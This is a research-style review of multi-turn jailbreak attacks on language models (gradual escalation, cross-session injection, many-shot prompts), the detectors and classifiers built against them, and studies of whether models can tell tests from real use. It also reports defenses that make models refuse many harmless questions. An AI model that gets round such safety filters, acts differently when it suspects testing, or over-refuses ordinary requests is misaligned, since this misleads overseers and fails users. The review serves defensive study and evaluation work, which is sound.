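Crescendo, an early multi-turn attack that Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan described in 2024, begins with innocuous questions and moves toward a harmful goal in small steps, building on what the model has already written. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran an automated version against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals and a limit of ten turns. It succeeded on 149, according to an automated scorer. The other 51 attempts stopped because the attacking model's prompt grew too long for the software, so every attempt that ran to the end succeeded. Successful conversations took about three user turns on average.

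In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness on a larger scale with 10,389 conversations of two to six user turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. They trained models to write the conversations, kept the conversations that worked against several target models, and used them to train the writing models again. They report that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns grows. Success increased most, by up to 44.8 percent at six turns, for kinds of harm where single prompts rarely worked.

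Some of this gain may come from how the researchers built the collection. They had selected the longer conversations for success, and a different program wrote the single prompts. In a smaller test, their trained models turned each of 50 new harmful requests into longer conversations. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| User turns | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
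|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2–6 | 16.8% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| 7–10 | 17.8% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Attacks spread over several turns had a higher success rate than single-turn attacks on all three models. Going past six turns raised the rate by another 1 or 2 points on two models and lowered it on Llama. The writers had mostly learned from conversations of two to six turns, and their longer conversations strayed further from the original request. The single-turn requests were the undisguised originals, so part of the improvement may come from rewording rather than the number of turns.

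The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the number of turns does. On the full collection, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated 83.3 percent of attacks on the DeepSeek model successful, while a GPT model rated 26.6 percent successful. People checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's answers and found neither judge reliable. Llama Guard labeled 60 percent of the harmless answers harmful. The GPT judge agreed with the human labels 13 percent of the time, and all of its errors were harmful answers it labeled harmless. Newer models also failed some of these tests. On 880 conversations that Song and colleagues wrote with the same method, the two judges rated 32.4 and 54.9 percent of attacks on GPT-5 successful.

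The user's messages in these conversations are scripted and stay the same whatever the model replies. A live attacker can react to a refusal, so the rates could be higher in practice.

### How weak evidence adds up

A detector that considers a whole conversation can combine clues that are too weak to justify flagging any one message. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, and that each turn in a conversation is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. If the turns are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

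odds of an attack after n turns = (1/999) × 1.5ⁿ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them into a probability.

| Turns | 1.5ⁿ | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.34% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 77% |

A per-request filter evaluates each turn separately, so it never rates an attack as more than slightly likely, even though the twenty turns together make one probable.

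The detector would still be too slow, because the average successful Crescendo conversation ended at about the third turn. With evidence this weak, its estimate of the probability of an attack would have risen to only a third of one percent by then. To reach 50 percent within three turns, an attacker would have to be about ten times as likely as an ordinary user to write each turn.

Real turns are not independent, so the 77 percent is too high. One fact about a user can explain many messages. A novelist writing about a poisoning may ask twenty questions about poisons, and after the first few, another adds little evidence about whether the user is an attacker. If the twenty turns contain only as much evidence as four independent ones, the probability is about 0.5 percent. A detector that multiplies the ratios as if the turns were independent will assign the novelist a higher probability of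 being an attacker with each question.

Attackers can choose messages that are each only 1.05 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. Twenty independent messages like this would raise the probability of an attack from about 0.1 percent to just 0.26 percent. Messages that are more likely to come from honest users should lower the estimate, because a detector that can only raise it will eventually flag anyone who talks for long enough.

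### Attacks spread over separate sessions

Combining evidence across a conversation does not help against an attack that sends only one message per conversation. Rayhan and Jahan (2026), in *Transient Turn Injection*, tested such an attack on 13 models. A second language model kept track of the exchanges and used the target's last reply to write each new message. It sent each message in a fresh session, so the target had no memory of the earlier ones.

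Rayhan and Jahan used 50 prompts per model. The share of unsafe responses was 2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 8 percent for three OpenAI models, 10 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and a version of DeepSeek R1, and 34 to 40 percent for four Gemini models. For PAIR, an earlier automated attack that refines a prompt using the conversation so far, the share was between 0 and 8 percent. All of these models are now old, and with 50 prompts, one response changes the result by 2 percentage points. Rayhan and Jahan attribute Claude's result to the way Anthropic trained it, but they compared finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than their safety training.

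A provider has to connect sessions from the same account to detect such an attack. Rayhan and Jahan suggest looking for repeated, slightly altered requests, adding up risk scores across sessions, and slowing down or banning accounts that keep probing. They acknowledge that aggressive blocking can make the service worse for other users. They also expect attackers to spread their requests over several accounts.

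Account histories are also harder to interpret than conversations. A business may serve thousands of customers through one account, so messages from unrelated people appear to be one person's history. Combining weak evidence from all these messages would make a large, ordinary business look like a persistent attacker.

### Many examples in one prompt

In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. The evidence of the attack is therefore visible in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) tested prompts with up to hundreds of examples. Prompts this long had become possible because developers had greatly increased how much text their models could process at once.

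The study found a power law relating the number of examples to the likelihood of a harmful answer. In its simplest form, with n examples and p(n) as the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, the law is:

−log p(n) = C × n^(−α)

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the answer is improbable and 0 when it is certain. C sets the starting level, and α sets how quickly examples reduce it. With invented values of C = 20 and α = 0.5, four times as many examples cut the negative log-likelihood in half:

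| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.0000002% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 16 | 5 | 0.67% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% |

A safety test with a handful of examples would reveal almost nothing wrong with this model. The steady decline in the middle column is a better warning because a tester can extrapolate it to prompts longer than those tested.

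Researchers attribute the pattern to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Anthropic's summary of *Many-shot Jailbreaking* reports that harmless tasks follow similar power laws as the number of examples grows. On this account, the model learns to comply the same way it would learn to label reviews or answer trivia questions. The paper also found that the attack tended to work better on larger models, possibly because they learn more from examples. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B and also attributed the attack to in-context learning.

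The weakness is difficult to remove because developers want models to learn from examples in their prompts. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) describes research in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving with prompts of up to a million tokens. A model that ignored patterns in its prompt would be safer from this attack but much less useful.

Additional safety training did not stop the attack. According to Rylan Schaeffer, one of the researchers on the 2024 study, fine-tuning increased the number of examples an attacker needed but left the scaling law in place. In the formula, C increases and α stays the same. If C doubles from 20 to 40 in the invented model, 256 examples give a probability of 8.2 percent instead of 29 percent, but an attacker whose prompt has room for 1,024 examples can bring it back to 29 percent.

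Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behavior to the prompt. This is meant to counter the effect of the harmful examples, which the paper treats as a gradual drift similar to what fine-tuning would cause. The method requires no training and no access to the model's weights, so a company could use it with a model it rents from someone else.

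Many-shot attacks succeed when the model learns from the hundreds of harmful exchanges in the prompt. These attacks should be easier to recognize than gradual escalation because the exchanges are themselves evidence of an attack. In gradual escalation, a detector has to find the evidence in how the messages relate to each other.

### Judging the whole conversation

The most direct approach is to give a detector every message at once, but the computation required grows quickly as the conversation gets longer. In a standard language model, attention compares each token with every other token, so a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens in total, requires about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer.

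Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, reduced this computation by processing the conversation in two stages. A small language model first processes each message separately, which takes only about 1.6 million comparisons per layer for the same conversation. It produces a summary vector for each message and keeps the hidden states of the individual tokens. A second network then compares the summaries, using the order of the messages and who wrote each one. It can also refer back to particular words in any message before it estimates the probability of a jailbreak.

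Researchers at the security company Zscaler trained this detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. They compared it with general-purpose models asked to judge the same conversations.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
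| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% |

A detector gains little from seeing the whole conversation if it cannot relate the parts to one another. Llama caught less than one percentage point more jailbreaks with the whole conversation than with four messages, even though the whole-conversation version assessed the user's intent, the potential harm and signs of known attacks separately and then took a majority vote.

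Hu and colleagues also replaced the second network with a plain average of the message summaries. This version caught 75.6 percent of jailbreaks and flagged 4.6 percent of harmless conversations. Averaging weakens the evidence from a few suspicious messages, but the simplified version still came close to Claude Opus 4.7. A large part of the detector's advantage over the general-purpose models therefore probably comes from its training on similar conversations. The training and test sets used several of the same public collections and types of synthetic attack, although the researchers removed overlapping conversations.

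The detector keeps only the 24 most recent messages and up to 256 tokens from each, so outside this benchmark it would drop most of a many-shot prompt sent as one long message. It excludes the model's final reply but not earlier ones, so its evidence may include harmful replies from earlier in the conversation. The results therefore do not show how often it would detect an attack before the first harmful answer.

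### Adding up risk as the conversation proceeds

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, designed a defense that updates its judgment at every turn. It needs no training because it uses written instructions to have a language model make three assessments:

1. How risky is the current message, on a scale from 1 to 5?
2. Does the conversation so far suggest a harmful goal?
3. Could the model's previous reply help someone cause harm?

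THRD combines the answers into a score for turn i:

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H

R is the risk of the current message, and H combines the other two assessments from the previous turn. The multiplier in front of H is 1 when the message looks harmless and 0 when it looks as dangerous as possible, so history counts more when the current message looks less dangerous. If the score has not fallen over three turns in a row, THRD adds a penalty.

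THRD answers normally if the score is at most 2.0, gives a more restricted answer if it is above 2.0 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. For example, a message with a risk of 2 gets a normal answer if nothing in the history is suspicious. If the history score H is 2.4, the same message scores 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8, and THRD refuses.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD against two automated attacks that adapt to the model's replies. X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan a conversation, and Tempest explores many branches of a conversation at once. For comparison, Ma and colleagues applied SAGE separately at each turn. SAGE is an instruction from Ding and colleagues that tells a model to check a request before answering. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on goals from HarmBench.

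| Model and attack | No defense | SAGE | THRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, X-Teaming | 100% | 86.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tempest | 84.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming | 86.7% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tempest | 84.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Checking each turn separately was enough to stop most Tempest attacks, so a detector does not always need to remember earlier turns to stop a multi-turn attack. X-Teaming was much harder to detect this way, at least on Qwen. SAGE also made the models refuse far too many harmless questions. On those in XSTest, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 9.6 to 61.2 percent and Llama's from 16.0 to 99.6 percent. THRD raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points on each model.

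The researchers removed parts of THRD and repeated the X-Teaming test on Llama to see how much the history contributed. When THRD assessed only the current message, attacks succeeded 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for the full system and 86.7 percent with no defense. Assessing the current message therefore provided most of the protection, but THRD needed the history to stop most of the remaining attacks.

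THRD refused at the first turn in 18 percent of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29 percent on Llama. It stopped most of the others at the second turn and nearly all by the third. Ma and colleagues infer that current attacks escalate in fairly predictable ways, and they expect attacks that spread harmful intent over much longer conversations to be harder to stop.

### When more context weakens the signal

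Adding earlier messages can also make detection worse. Sheta and colleagues studied GradSafe, an existing detector for single prompts. It pairs a prompt with a short compliant reply, such as "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which describes how changing the model's weights would affect the probability of that reply. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe uses cosine similarity to compare a new prompt's gradient with the average for known harmful prompts.

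The researchers applied it to conversations by scoring a sliding window of user turns and taking the highest score. They used 537 attacks written by people and the 149 successful Crescendo attacks. For harmless conversations, they used 2,000 real ones from the WildChat collection, with a range of lengths similar to that of the human-written attacks. The table shows the AUROC for different window sizes on Llama 3.1 8B.

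| User turns scored together | Human attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. As a simplified example, suppose that a harmful turn produces the gradient (1, 0), which lies in the reference direction, and an ordinary turn produces (0, 1). If gradients add up, one harmful turn and one ordinary turn give (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the reference direction. With three ordinary turns, the total is (1, 3) and the similarity falls to 0.32, because the harmful turn makes up a smaller part of the total.

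On Crescendo attacks, the detector did no better than chance when given single turns, and with longer windows it usually ranked successful attacks as safer than real users' conversations. The attacks used neutral, formal language, whereas the real conversations often contained emotional or sensitive material. The detector also wasn't given the model's replies, where the harmful content usually appeared. Hu and colleagues' detector and THRD both use the model's replies, which may be one reason they had better results, although the three studies used different attacks and different harmless conversations.

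The dilution explanation does not fit every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC for human attacks was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every window size, and scoring the entire history worked best. A developer would therefore have to choose the window size separately for each model.

Unrealistic test data can hide all of these problems. When Sheta and colleagues used 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, mostly short exchanges about topics such as cooking and travel, the three-turn detector had an AUROC of 0.98. The threshold they chose on this data flagged 8.7 percent of the harmless conversations, but it flagged 90.9 percent of conversations from WildChat. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or safety tests, so not every flag was a mistake. The researchers kept these conversations because real traffic includes such messages.

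### The cost to honest users

Long conversations give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in 18 percent of harmless conversations with twenty user turns, and in 39 percent of those with fifty. But errors are likely to cluster, because a subject that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more. Fewer people would then be flagged, but the same people, such as nurses, novelists and security workers, would be flagged repeatedly.

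Judging the conversation as a whole avoids some of this repetition, but most flags could still be wrong because attacks are rare. In a test where 42 percent of conversations were jailbreaks, 95.9 percent of the flags from Hu and colleagues' detector were correct. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 3 percent of its flags would be correct.

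Checking earlier turns also takes time and storage. On a single consumer graphics card, THRD added about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama, mostly to analyze the history. A provider can shorten the history, but may lose turns needed to understand the latest one. To connect separate sessions, the provider must keep users' messages or risk scores after a conversation ends, which reduces every user's privacy.

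Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses everything else in that conversation, even if the user changes the subject, so one false alarm blocks all later requests there. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for general use. Their over-refusal test, XSTest, consists of single questions, so it does not measure how false alarms affect the rest of a conversation. When they let conversations continue after a refusal, the success rate of X-Teaming on Llama rose from 1.6 to 5.2 percent.

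## Separate detectors and attackers who adapt to them

A provider can also run a separate detector alongside the model that reads requests, replies or both and stops an exchange that looks harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best documented. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted content. Anthropic's own researchers produced most of the published figures on the system.

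### Training a filter from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built the first version to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made the training data in four steps:

1. They wrote rules for both permitted and restricted content. In chemistry, for example, explaining high-school lessons is permitted and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not.
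2. A language model without safety training wrote requests covering these rules, with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Software translated, reworded and disguised the examples, and a model wrote more attacks from descriptions of known types.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless requests from contractors.

To cover a new kind of harm, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

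The researchers trained two classifiers on this data. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as an estimate exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and estimates of 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.30, it would stop at the third token, although the four estimates average 0.27.

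Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed the classifiers to raise the false-positive rate on real multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on Anthropic's website, reports that these classifiers reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The attacks used methods that were not in the training data. The classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant difference. Refusals of chemistry questions rose more noticeably.

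Anthropic also paid people to red-team an earlier prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, 183 active participants failed to find one that worked on all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Those hours of testing were therefore not done on the version with the low refusal rate.

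In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got it to answer all eight in the first five days. Over the next two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### The attacker's problem

Let M(x) be the model's reply to an input x, H the amount of harmful help in that reply, and D the detector's score for the exchange. The attacker looks for an input x that satisfies two conditions:

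H(M(x)) ≥ h and D(x, M(x)) < τ

Here, h is the least help that would be useful to the attacker, and τ is the detector's threshold. A test on a fixed set of old attacks measures the share that meet both conditions, but a real attacker needs only one input that meets them and can use what it learns from each refusal to choose the next attempt.

If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing from failure would still have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.956⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because repeating a method that the detector recognizes well gains little, while a method that exploits a gap may work almost every time. The average success rate of old attacks is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

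*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers, who tailor their attacks to each defense, defeated many published ones. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and found that jailbreak success rates depend on the assumed attacker, the number of attempts, the judge and the defense. They recommend fixing the number of attempts before a test and reporting results for that number.

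An attack is impossible only if no input meets both conditions. A detector could guarantee this by flagging everything, and the prototype that refused 44 percent of traffic was a partial step in that direction. A strict limit on false alarms makes attacks much harder to rule out, because some harmful exchanges closely resemble harmless ones. A threshold high enough to let the harmless ones through may also let through the harmful ones that resemble them.

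### Reading the request and reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the first system. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking material, and the input classifier missed it. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it looked harmful only when read with the request, and the output classifier did not have access to the request.

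The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This increased the cost of the safeguards by half. To reduce it, they eventually added a much cheaper first check:

1. A linear probe reads Claude's hidden states and scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange classifier also scores the exchange. This happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic.
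3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score and uses the total to decide whether to refuse.

A false alarm from the probe does not by itself cause a refusal, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low. The final system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

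| System | Cost, relative to first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The detection system now needs far less compute, roughly 1 percent of what running the model takes, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38 percent rate in the 2025 study. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the version in the table's first row, which the researchers built for the new study.

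The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because successful attacks were rare. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12 percent. The final system may well be harder to break, but one discovery in 1,736 hours of red-teaming is too few to measure the improvement precisely. The versions also protected different models, and the reward rules changed between tests.

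### Layers, patches and limits on attempts

Adding a second detector means an attacker has to evade both. If two detectors each miss 5 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If both miss the same attacks, 5 percent still get through.

Sharma and colleagues tested layered defenses on a sample of prompts from their red-teaming program. Attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were also less closely correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

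Another layer of detection runs after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of each conversation, including the type of harm and a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. They also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

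According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, the assessments only mark conversations for further investigation. A 1 percent false-positive rate is therefore more acceptable here than in a filter that refuses requests. The 78 percent figure measures agreement with another classifier, which makes its own mistakes. Because the same model writes both the reply and the assessment, an attack that misleads it when it writes the reply may also mislead it when it writes the assessment.

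Developers can quickly retrain a detector to block an attack once they know about it. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the model's return to July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to the Miami Herald. A US government testing center checked the new safeguards. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

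The Decoder reports that the new filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The 99 percent figure is for a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would handle a new one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

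Limiting repeated attempts gives the attacker fewer chances to learn. In the example with a 4.4 percent chance of success per attempt, closing an account after five failures would reduce the attacker's overall chance from 89 to 20 percent. During Anthropic's public demonstration, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, an average of nearly 900 each, and the classifiers stayed the same. Anthropic points out that on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness. But an attacker can get around a limit by opening more accounts, and a strict limit could lock out a chemist whose legitimate questions often cause false alarms.

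### Whether attackers can always get through

So far, skilled attackers have found a way past nearly every defense they have seriously tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They report none for the final version with the probe, which is encouraging but does not prove that none exist.

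A defense that attackers can eventually beat may still slow them down. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, and more than 7 hours to develop a new method for the second. In Anthropic's own tests, the times did not rise steadily from version to version. The four jailbreaks that got answers to every question from the system with separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the exchange classifier took 100. The single high-risk jailbreak for the final version took 30 hours, although it did not get answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. These times are self-reported and come from very few cases, so they do not establish a trend.

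The delay also depends heavily on which harms the developer has worked to protect against. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports AISI tests in which a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In AISI's data, differences in model capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort that companies put into their defenses.

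Such differences disappear in a pass-or-fail test, because every system fails. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, instead ranks four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a scale for rating individual jailbreaks. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it, each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 for each of four properties:

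- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
- how many kinds of task it works on
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The group advises against relying on the scale while it is still a draft.

An attack may also get past the detector but produce worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, 32.3 percent with the first disguise, and 49 percent with the second. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the first disguise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. The second removed only about half, which suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

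Blocking only some of an attacker's questions helps most when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues show this with a simple model based on their most successful red-teamer, who got detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This estimate would be far too low for an attacker who had a universal jailbreak that could supply every step, could retry failed steps, or could find the missing answers elsewhere.

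AISI calls the time gained by strong safeguards an "adaptation buffer" for society to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. Open-weight models can shorten that period, because anyone who runs one can disable its filters and cheaply remove its refusal training. Davies reports that open models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A filter that adds many hours to an attack on one service therefore gives little protection once the attacker can get the same help from an open model.

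## How well models tell tests from real use

Developers and government institutes judge models and their safeguards largely by testing them. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, the results are a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, so researchers want to know how well models can tell tests from real use. The most direct method is to show a model a transcript of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test. This measures how well the model can recognize a test when asked, but not how often it considers the possibility unprompted or whether doing so changes its behavior.

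### The first large comparison

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to systematically measure how well models tell tests from real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between tests and real use, and between chats and agent tasks. Nine leading models classified each transcript in response to five differently worded questions, and two people classified transcripts for comparison.

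| Transcripts | Best models (AUROC) | People (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.71–0.77 | 0.81 |
| Agent tasks | 0.95 | 0.996 |
| All | 0.83 | about 0.92 |

The overall human figure comes from Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which cites it as an upper bound. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best both overall and on agent tasks. An agent transcript often contains files, commands and web pages, so it offers more clues than a short chat. Even on agent tasks, the model's AUROC of 0.95 means it ranked about 5 percent of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.4 percent for the two people.

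Some models could also identify whether a test was about safety or capability. When the question stated that the transcript was a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the purpose correctly 93 percent of the time and GPT-4o 89 percent. Without that hint, Claude was right 84 percent of the time. When the question was open-ended and did not mention testing, Claude was right nearly half the time.

All nine models answered "test" too often. AUROC does not reveal this bias because it depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts. The bias matters more outside an experiment, where tests are much rarer, so most of a model's "test" answers could be wrong, just as most of a jailbreak detector's flags can be wrong when attacks are rare.

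### Choosing questions for each model

Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions from a pool of 28 by how well they worked for GPT-4.1, and then used them for every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, suspected that this understated what other models could do. Their benchmark works as follows:

1. The researchers collect 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For agent tests, they run each model afresh so that the transcripts reflect its own behavior.
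2. They take about a fifth of the transcripts and try every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20. For each model, they keep the combination with the highest AUROC.
3. The model reads each transcript and answers its chosen questions, with 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use".
4. The average answer is the transcript's score.
5. The researchers calculate AUROC from the scores.

With K questions and v_k as the answer to question k, the score for a transcript τ is:

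P(eval)(τ) = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

If a model answers "test" to four of five questions, the transcript scores 0.8. This score is the share of "test" answers, not a calibrated probability. Because the questions overlap heavily, agreement among the answers is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent.

Some questions worked well for one model and badly for another. For five of six leading models, the best set of questions included one about who benefits from the exchange, but GPT-5.4's answers to that question distinguished tests from real use no better than chance. No question was in the best set for all six models. Choosing questions separately for each model raised AUROC by up to 0.08 over Needham and colleagues' fixed set, although three of the six gained nothing.

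There are 21,699 ways to choose between one and five questions from 20, so the chosen set may partly fit quirks of the transcripts used to select it. Li and colleagues checked this on four models, using transcripts they had held back. The chosen set beat the fixed set for three models and did about equally well for GPT-5.4. The table shows results on the full collection for all 12 models.

| Models | AUROC |
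|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78–0.81 |

Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Size may explain part of the increase for Claude, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. The newest models in the table came out in March 2026, so 0.89 may understate what current models can do.

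These scores are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because the transcripts and questions changed. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on Needham and colleagues' transcripts and 0.76 on the new ones, a drop about as large as the difference between GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.4's scores.

### Who wrote the real conversations

An AI model's style can make a real conversation look more or less like a test. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues took real coding sessions by six models and had each model judge about 50 transcripts from each of the six. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the most like real use. These sessions scored 0.155 lower than the others on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more like real use.

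The researchers then divided the variation in scores by source. The model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25 percent, the model acting as judge for 27.08 percent, and particular pairings of the two for 3.21 percent. The rest came from differences between transcripts and other unexplained variation. Since every transcript came from real use, which model wrote the replies should ideally have made no difference.

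Giving judge models different mixes of real conversations can change which judge appears best at recognizing tests. Suppose one judge receives real conversations written mostly by Claude and another receives ones written mostly by GPT models. Even if the two judges are equally good, the first will probably have a higher AUROC, because its real conversations are easier to distinguish from tests.

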